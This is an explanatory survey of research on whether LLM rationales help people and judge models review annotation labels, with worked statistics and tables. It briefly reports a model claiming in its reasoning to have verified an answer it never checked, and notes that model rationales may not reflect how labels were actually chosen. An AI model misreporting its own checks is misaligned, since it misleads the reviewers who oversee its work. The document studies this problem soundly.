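Let t be the share of correct labels that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong labels that it accepts. The difference t − f measures how well the reviewer tells correct labels from wrong ones. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. An explanation helps the reviewer only if it increases this difference.

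Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, using 1,881 utterances from online mathematics tutoring. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked one of eleven labels per utterance and gave a short justification. Then either the same model or a different one checked the label against the codebook and kept or revised it. Average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32 without a check, 0.44 when a different model checked and 0.64 when the same model did. Some pairs of models made the labels worse. The paper describes Claude's checks of GPT's labels as harmful in one passage and helpful in another, so it is not a reliable guide to which pairs to use.

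The size of these gains is also doubtful. To build the reference labels, one researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every utterance, and an outside reviewer decided the 501 they disagreed on, choosing Gemini's label 53% of the time. Gemini's labels therefore matched the final reference on about 88% of the utterances. Yet in the experiment, Gemini's unchecked labels were not consistently better than the other models', which agreed poorly with the reference. A better first prompt might therefore have achieved much of what the check did. The experiment also had no condition where a different model checked the label without its rationale, so it can't show whether the rationale helped.

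Self-review did not measurably improve expert annotation. When Tseng and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o criticise and revise their own labels, average accuracy fell by 0.3 and 1.4 points respectively, both within the margin of error.

### What the reasoning does to a judge's verdict

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed LLM judges a question and another model's answer, either alone or with the chain of thought that led to it. This was the missing comparison, though on answers to questions instead of labels. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct, which counted as acceptance, and "uncertain" otherwise.

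In one setting, Qwen3-8B judged the larger Qwen3-32B's answers to short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Of these answers, 35.6% were correct. The table converts the published rates into numbers of answers.

| Per 1,000 answers | Accepted without the reasoning | Accepted with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 356 correct answers | 270 | 352 |
| 644 wrong answers | 368 | 584 |
| Total | 638 | 936 |

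Showing the judge the reasoning raised its acceptance rate from 63.8% to 93.6% and lowered its agreement with the truth from 54.6% to 41.2%. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the truth 35.6% of the time. The judge became more lenient, but also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since the gap between its acceptance rates for the two fell from 19 points to 8.

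In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It put the song on the wrong album, settled on the wrong woman, and then wrote that it had made sure. Everything after the first mistake is consistent, and the claimed check adds no evidence, so a judge that lacks the correct answer has nothing to compare the reasoning against.

Simple agreement can hide the problem. On grade-school mathematics, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of those answers were correct, and the judge was now accepting 99% of them. On harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

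### Whether a stronger judge is safe

Stronger judges were less easily misled by weak reasoning, but this had a drawback. The next table shows acceptance rates for factual questions from the same dataset, calculated from the published figures. Each cell gives the percentage accepted without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Who answered | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
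| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78 → 98 | 18 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 |

When Claude could see Qwen3-8B's reasoning, it accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also stopped accepting more than a third of the correct ones. Its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0% only because 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered Claude's agreement from about 81% to 74%. Of the three models, only DeepSeek became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

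DeepSeek's reasoning misled all three judges. GPT-4o's agreement with the truth fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suspect this happened because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this explanation. Newer judges may do better, but the models they check will also improve, so the result is hard to dismiss as a weakness of 2025 models.

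The judges in this experiment gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning, and a judge that worked through the question might resist better, though not completely. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of thought and had o4-mini, a reasoning model, look for them. When o4-mini missed an error, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" without checking it, though such phrases partly just restate the verdict. More usefully, the paper found that o4-mini caught more errors in steps with concrete mathematical content than in steps made of procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute". A reviewer of labels mostly reads ordinary prose, which offers less to verify.

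### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another version, they made one sentence false by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted.

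| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the drop came from the true sentences. The false one added at most five points to it, and making more sentences false had no consistent effect. GPT-4o's acceptance rate even rose to 23.4% in the version with the most falsehoods. The judges seem to have reacted mainly to the interruption.

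The answers hadn't changed and 44.8% of them were correct, so the lower acceptance rates didn't mean better judgment. Even if every answer GPT-4o accepted was right, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones after reading four true sentences about nature. DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of them. Here the stronger judges were affected more by text that had no bearing on the answer.

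### What to ask the reviewer

These judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, which they often couldn't know. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gave judges everything they needed and varied the question.

The explanations in this study tell people why their request was denied under a set of rules. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

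Write each sufficient reason for the refusal as a set of facts, R₁ to Rₖ, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant can change. Acting on the explanation can reverse the decision only if C contains at least one fact from every reason:

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

Here R₁ = {assets}, R₂ = {home} and C = {assets}. C contains nothing from R₂, so the explanation fails. A program can check this exactly, so Arunkumar V had a firm standard for evaluating the judges.

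Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. The AUROC in the table measures how well each rating separates explanations that work from those that fail (0.5 is chance).

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
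|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked whether an explanation gave a true reason, the judges passed nearly all of them. They were mostly right, since most of the explanations did name a true reason, but this was the wrong question for finding explanations that don't work. Asking about the outcome made the judge apply the remaining rules to the changed case, and GPT-6 Luna then separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly.

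Asking the specific question first also improved answers to the vague one. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of overall quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when it had just considered the outcome, compared with 0.89 when it rated the same explanations in a separate call.

For annotation, the lesson is to replace "Is this rationale correct?" with a question that can be answered from the codebook and the item. For a "restating" label, the reviewer could check whether the teacher changed any of the student's words. For the fence post comment, it could check whether the definition of "toxic" would apply equally to "They're lecturing a fence post". Arunkumar V tested eligibility and access rules, which are much more exact than most codebooks, so the gain may be smaller on questions of tone. Qwen3.8-27B's 0.67 also shows that a judge can do poorly even with a good question, and only the comparison with known outcomes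 revealed the problem.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

A researcher may also want to ask the reviewer which part of the reasoning decided the label. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that language models are bad at answering this, at least in mathematics.

They measured how much each step mattered by having the model finish its solution many times from the same point. Let V(s) be the probability that it reaches its original final answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) the probability once it has also written step a. The step's importance is

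A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Two steps in one geometry solution read almost alike. The first suggested a possible "error in the problem setup", and the probability didn't change. The later one suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Steps that changed the probability by more than 10 points were rare, at 1.8% of all steps in the main test. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. The higher figure may overstate the models' ability, because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to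 spot.

The measure captures how much a step changed the outcome, so a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues also tested only models as readers, not people.

In one of their smaller tests, which is closer to annotation, Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the narrator of a personal story was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt hinted that the narrator was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%. In most of those hinted cases, there was no decisive sentence for a reviewer to find.

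### Three models that discuss their labels

The most favourable evidence comes from the expert annotation tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting had brought no gain. Tseng and colleagues imitated the way human coders settle disagreements:

1. Three models label the item independently, with reasons.
2. If all three labels match, that label is final.
3. Otherwise, each model receives all the labels and reasons and labels the item again.
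4. After at most two such rounds, a majority vote settles whatever disagreement remains.

They tried three trios of models, with two, one or no reasoning models. In the trio they describe most fully, accuracy and agreement rose over the rounds of discussion on all five datasets, and the discussion beat a majority vote on the models' initial labels. By the end, the models agreed almost perfectly, with fewer than ten items still in dispute.

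The reasons may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment had no version in which the models exchanged only labels, and a model might change its label just because the other two disagreed with it.

The discussions also often failed to reach the right label even when at least one model had started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model of the three, rarely changed its label, even when it was wrong and another model had given the right label with valid reasons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but not reliably in the right direction, so all three models could end up agreeing on Claude's mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model may be overconfident, or that it may write more persuasive arguments. Persuasiveness would explain why the other models adopted Claude's labels, but not why Claude rarely changed its own.

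### Why agreement doesn't show that the label is right

Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so

P(right | agree) = P(both right) / (P(both right) + P(both wrong))

If two models each assign the correct binary label 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a label they agree on has a 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% chance of being correct, so agreement is good evidence. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 87.5%. If it repeats all of them, the chance is 80%, the same as with the first model alone.

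Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. An LLM judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepts mistakes it would also have made.

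Grading with a rubric shows the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a decision model that writes no text. On all seven datasets that mainly used rating scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For learners' essays, the weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and humans. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. The ability to reason before answering therefore did little to make the LLMs' errors different from Jev's. Some of these apparent errors may reflect a stricter reading of the rubric that all the judges share, since the human raters worked from different instructions.

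Giving one model several roles is an even weaker safeguard. In a preliminary test for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, copies of the same model with different expert personas agreed with kappas of 0.68 to 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for different models with the same persona. A panel of personas would therefore agree closely mainly because its members were all the same model.

Letting the models discuss their labels weakens the evidence further. Agreement between two models offers some support for a label when they worked independently, but after they have read each other's arguments it may only mean that one switched to the other's answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* describes the extreme case as "confabulation consensus", in which many models settle on the same wrong answer with similar reasoning. Researchers who run a discussion should therefore keep the first, independent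 labels, because the final ones no longer show which items were hard.

This matters for the common practice of saving work by reviewing only disagreements. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), models tagged 257 papers with the concerns each paper raised. The researchers provisionally kept the 217 matching sets of tags and sent the other 40 papers to GPT-6 Astra, which had to justify its decision with evidence from the paper. They were right to keep the matching sets only provisionally, because if one in ten were wrong, about 22 papers would have errors that looking at disagreements could not reveal. Finding those errors requires checking a random sample against human labels, as with the labels that a verifier accepts.

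## Having people read the reasoning to correct labels and codebooks

A model's explanation can help a person confirm a correct label without helping them notice a wrong one. In an experiment on re-annotation, wrong labels made people less accurate, and adding the model's explanation made no difference. Explanations may be more useful for finding unclear rules in a codebook, but experts improved a codebook far more by writing down their own reasons for difficult cases than by editing a model's proposed changes.

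### Correcting single labels

Wang and colleagues, who built the verifier with 150 features, also tested what people should see when they re-label the items it flags. Participants saw the text alone, the text with the model's label, or the text with both the label and the explanation. One task was stance detection, and the other used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second.

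On SNLI, people were most accurate when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. On stance detection, the three groups didn't differ significantly. People did better with more help when the model was right, but when it was wrong, seeing its label lowered their accuracy, and the explanation didn't prevent this.

Whether assistance helps therefore depends on which labels people review. Let c be the share of those labels that are correct, g the accuracy people gain from seeing a correct label, and h the accuracy they lose from seeing a wrong one. The overall effect is

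c × g − (1 − c) × h

Suppose g is 10 percentage points and h is 20. If 80% of the labels are correct, assistance raises accuracy by 4 points. But a verifier is meant to flag wrong labels for people to review. In the classroom experiment, about 82% of the flagged labels were wrong, and at that rate assistance would lower accuracy by nearly 15 points. Reviewers who know that most flagged labels are wrong might trust them less, but it seems safer to hide each label until the reviewer has chosen their own.

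Reviewed labels also make poor reference labels, because a model's accuracy on them partly reflects its influence on the reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, some with suggestions from a model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People adopted them so often that the mix of labels moved towards the model's. Scoring the model against assisted labels instead of unassisted ones raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

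People do not necessarily become more careful after seeing errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked ten tables of emissions data that an AI had already annotated. Errors in the first three tables had no clear effect on how they handled the other seven. People who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. Researchers can measure how careful reviewers are by mixing in some labels known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers change.

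Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer, which is worse than copying it every time, and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. To score 72.5%, they must have corrected at least 31% of the model's wrong answers, even if they accepted all its right ones. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5%.

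The published statistics imply only about 20 people per group, but a gap of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance. The most likely reason this result differs from Wang and colleagues' is that a law school test question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, while a tweet contains less of what a reader needs to check an argument about its stance.

### Showing the reasoning without the label

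Another option is to show people the model's reasoning and hide its label. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *ReasonScaffold* on 500 utterances from conversations. The two tasks were to label each utterance's sentiment and to decide whether it expressed an opinion.

1. Four annotators per task label every utterance using only the task guidelines.
2. A language model writes examples of each category and a step-by-step analysis of each utterance.
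3. The annotators read this reasoning and reconsider their labels. They are supposed to change one only if the reasoning points out something they had overlooked or clarifies a boundary.

| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

The experiment measured agreement between annotators, and Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge that this doesn't show the labels became more correct. Two people who read the same misleading analysis could both switch to the same wrong label. The experiment also had no group that reviewed its labels without seeing the reasoning, and a second look alone might have corrected some slips.

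They argue that the annotators weren't simply following the model, because they changed labels in both directions, for example between positive and negative. But annotators who followed the model would also have done this if its reasoning favoured different labels for different utterances. Hiding the model's label offers limited protection, since its analysis of an utterance often makes the label obvious.

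It is surprising that so few changes raised kappa so much. Kappa can be written as

κ = 1 − D / E

where D is the share of utterances on which two annotators disagree and E is the share expected by chance. If each annotator changes 0.74% of the sentiment labels, D can fall by at most 1.48 percentage points. For kappa to rise by 0.22, E can't be much more than 1.48 / 0.22 ≈ 6.7%. That is possible only if about 96% of the utterances have the same label, presumably "neutral". D would then have been at most 0.24 × 6.7% ≈ 1.6% at the start, or eight of the 500 utterances. The near-perfect agreement on sentiment therefore comes from settling about seven utterances per pair of annotators, and a dataset with more varied labels might give a quite different result.

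### Human and model reasons for the same score

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) provides some evidence against trusting a label more when the model's reasons resemble the reviewer's own. Seven models scored 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers used text embeddings to measure how similar each model's reasons were to those of one trained rater, with a maximum similarity of 1.

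| Model | Weighted kappa with the rater | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

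Hua and colleagues conclude that models gave reasons more similar to the rater's when their scores matched. But in their figures, the reasons of six of the seven models were slightly more similar when the scores were a point apart. Each average covers at most 19 emails, so it is safest to say that agreement on scores and similarity of reasons are unrelated in this sample. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater on scores, but its reasons were among the least similar.

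The measure is also seriously flawed because the researchers deleted all non-English characters before comparing the texts, which removed any Chinese phrases that the rationales quoted as evidence. Still, a reviewer shouldn't reject a score just because the model's reasons are unfamiliar, or accept one just because the reasons sound right.

### Repairing the codebook in a loop

Correcting a label fixes one item. If an unclear rule caused the mistake, clarifying the rule could fix every similar item, including those nobody has reviewed. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to do this:

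1. Policy experts label a small set of examples under a written policy.
2. GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
3. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text.
4. GPT-4 labels the examples again under the new text, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied.

OpenAI said this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours, but its announcement gave no figures on whether the revised policies produced better labels. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* objected that nobody can know whether GPT-4 reports its reasons accurately. The objection is fair because GPT-4 gives the reasons after the label.

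The loop can still work when the rationale is inaccurate about how GPT-4 chose its label. The experts already know that the labels differ, and the rationale gives them one reading of the policy that would lead to GPT-4's label. They can check whether the text allows that reading. If it does, the text needs clarifying, even if GPT-4 reached its label some other way.

### Models that reason from a supplied policy

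OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight reasoning models built for this kind of work. They take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the policy, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an editor can change a sentence in the policy and rerun the model. The editor can also read the reasoning the model wrote before the label, which GPT-4 didn't provide in the 2023 loop.

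OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with the general-purpose model they were built on, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version. In the main test, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under all of them. The last two columns give F1 on public test sets.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
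|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The 46.3% accuracy understates how well gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did on individual policies, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each prompt had contained five policies and the errors were independent, the model would have been right about 86% of the time on each policy, and the base model about 80%. On the public test sets, which don't use this all-or-nothing scoring, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b led the base model by only two or three points.

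OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. They are also much cheaper to run, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which texts Safety Reasoner should examine. Reasoning from a policy helps most when the policy changes often or there are few labelled examples.

OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. It chose not to train the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning. That avoids the pressure that made reasoning less open in Google's training run, but doesn't make the reasoning accurate. For example, an editor who reads that a post breaks the rule on naming private individuals should first check that the policy has such a rule.

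Part of that check is easy to automate. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests asking the model to list the numbers of the rules it applied, and a short script could then confirm that those rules exist. This wouldn't show whether the rules determined the label. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a second model to check that the reasoning relies only on criteria stated in the policy.

The guide recommends asking the model to decide first and then briefly justify the decision, so the rationale in the output is again written after the fact. The separate reasoning is a better place for an editor to see how the model read the policy. The guide also sensibly advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

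Reasoning doesn't always improve the labels themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on in another model that accepts custom policies raised F1 on five of nine policies and lowered it on three. The largest changes were a rise from 0.72 to 0.83 on a gaming policy and a fall from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film policy. A team could reasonably leave reasoning on while repairing a policy and turn it off to label the full dataset, as long as it tests the repaired policy with reasoning off.

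### An ambiguous rule found and fixed

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* tested a version of the loop in which a model, instead of an expert, explains the errors and edits the text. People supplied only the original guidelines and the correct labels for ten documents. The task was to find mentions of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts, with the exact start, end and type of each. The researchers had three hypotheses:

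- Adding the human guidelines to the prompt improves the labels.
- Reasoning models follow guidelines better than non-reasoning ones.
- A model can improve the guidelines by studying its errors on a few documents.

The table shows F1 on 100 other documents per dataset, using the reasoning version of each model.

| Dataset | Model | Short instructions | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
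| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The results clearly support the first hypothesis. The second also held in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.26, but the GPT-5 and Gemini comparisons were between less and more reasoning, because the "non-reasoning" versions were GPT-5 at low effort and Gemini with its smallest reasoning allowance.

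The evidence for the third hypothesis is weaker. Every revision helped a little, but only four of the nine gains were statistically significant (all three for Gemini, and one for GPT-5, on BioRED). Most of the benefit came from the original guidelines.

One revision concerned the disease guidelines, which required annotators to mark classes of disease but leave out general terms and biological processes. The guidelines were unclear about whether to mark conditions listed as features of a patient or a syndrome. For example, one abstract described a family with microcephaly and short stature. The correct labels marked both as disease classes, but GPT-5 marked neither.

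1. GPT-5 had missed seven disease classes in the ten documents, which made this its most common type of error. The model received these misses along with mentions it had labelled correctly, and had to explain the difference. It wrote that it had been treating conditions in lists as mere symptoms.
2. It turned this explanation into a general rule with exceptions.
3. It added the rule to the guidelines. The new text said to mark each condition in such a list, including lists after phrases such as "characterized by", but not general terms or biological processes.

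With the new rule, GPT-5 missed one disease class instead of seven, and it correctly labelled five specific diseases that it had previously labelled as modifiers. But in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation", it now marked "copper accumulation" as a disease class, which it hadn't done before. The rule excluded biological processes, but evidently didn't make clear enough that copper accumulation is one.

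### Whose reasons improve a codebook

Reading a model's reasons may not be a good use of experts' time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* compared three ways for two education experts to help revise a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors say. Six LLMs first labelled 6,595 utterances and gave reasons, and another model used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

In the first method, the model proposed revisions and the experts approved, rejected or edited them. In the second, the experts answered questions the model generated about unclear rules. In the third, the experts labelled difficult cases and explained their choices without seeing the LLMs' labels, and the model revised the codebook to fit. The table shows how closely the six LLMs' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other utterances.

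| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | none | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Having experts edit the model's revisions achieved almost nothing. When six models disagree about where a boundary lies, their reasons show that it is unclear, but only the experts know where it should be. Experts have to say where it should be when they explain real cases, but if they only look over a well-written proposal, they may never consider the cases that caused the problem.

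The comparison is not entirely fair. The third method changed 24 labels in the codebook, while the experts edited only 12 with the first method. They also always used the third method last. The three hours can't replace the 300, because the experts had spent six months on the project before they gave their reasons. They had labelled the test utterances during those months, so some of their reasons may have come from the test data.

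Many projects have human labels but no record of the reasons behind them. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) used reasoning models to infer the annotators' possible reasons, then used these to refine the guidelines. This raised agreement among the LLM raters and between those raters and human annotators. The inferred reasons are guesses, but unlike a model's reasons for its own labels, they have to account for the labels people chose.

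### Testing the revised text on fresh items

A revised codebook will usually do better on the items that prompted the revision, but the copper example shows that the new text can cause errors elsewhere. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* cites an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised labelling prompts without reference labels to check them against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy.

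Choosing between versions adds another source of error. Suppose an editor tries five equally good wordings on the same 50 items, and exactly one of any two wordings is right on 15% of the items. The difference between two wordings' scores then has a standard error of √(0.15 / 50) ≈ 5.5 points, by the formula in the section on accuracy. The best of the five would score about 4.5 points above their average by luck alone.

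The final test therefore needs items that weren't used to write or choose the text. Detecting a five-point improvement takes about 470 items, as with any comparison of two prompts. People should label these items without seeing the model's labels, and they should use the revised codebook, because old reference labels may follow a reading that the revision ruled out. In the tutoring project, the experts didn't recheck labels they had already agreed on, so some of the apparent errors under their final codebook may come from outdated labels.

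### When the rationale points to the wrong clause

Suppose an editor reads the explanation imagined earlier for Haiku's label on the fence post comment, which was that the comment belittles another person. The obvious fix is to add a sentence to the codebook saying that a mild jibe doesn't count as disrespect.

But the label depended on the word "You're". The new sentence might correct the label on this comment while Haiku kept flagging harmless comments that address somebody. It might also make Haiku miss mildly worded insults that the crowd considered toxic. The codebook would be longer, and the main problem would remain because the clause on disrespect hadn't caused it.

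Before acting on an explanation, the editor can test it by changing something other than the stated reason, as Yue and Vance did when they replaced "You're" with "They're". For an LLM judge, the editor could remove or swap a source label, since Tapwal and colleagues found that source labels alone can shift verdicts.

A better fix might be to say that addressing someone directly is not in itself disrespectful. Haiku might ignore that sentence too, if the habit comes from its training. To find out, the editor can compare how often Haiku flags new harmless comments that contain "you" with how often it flags those that don't. If the fix worked, the gap between the two rates should shrink without Haiku missing more of the toxic comments.
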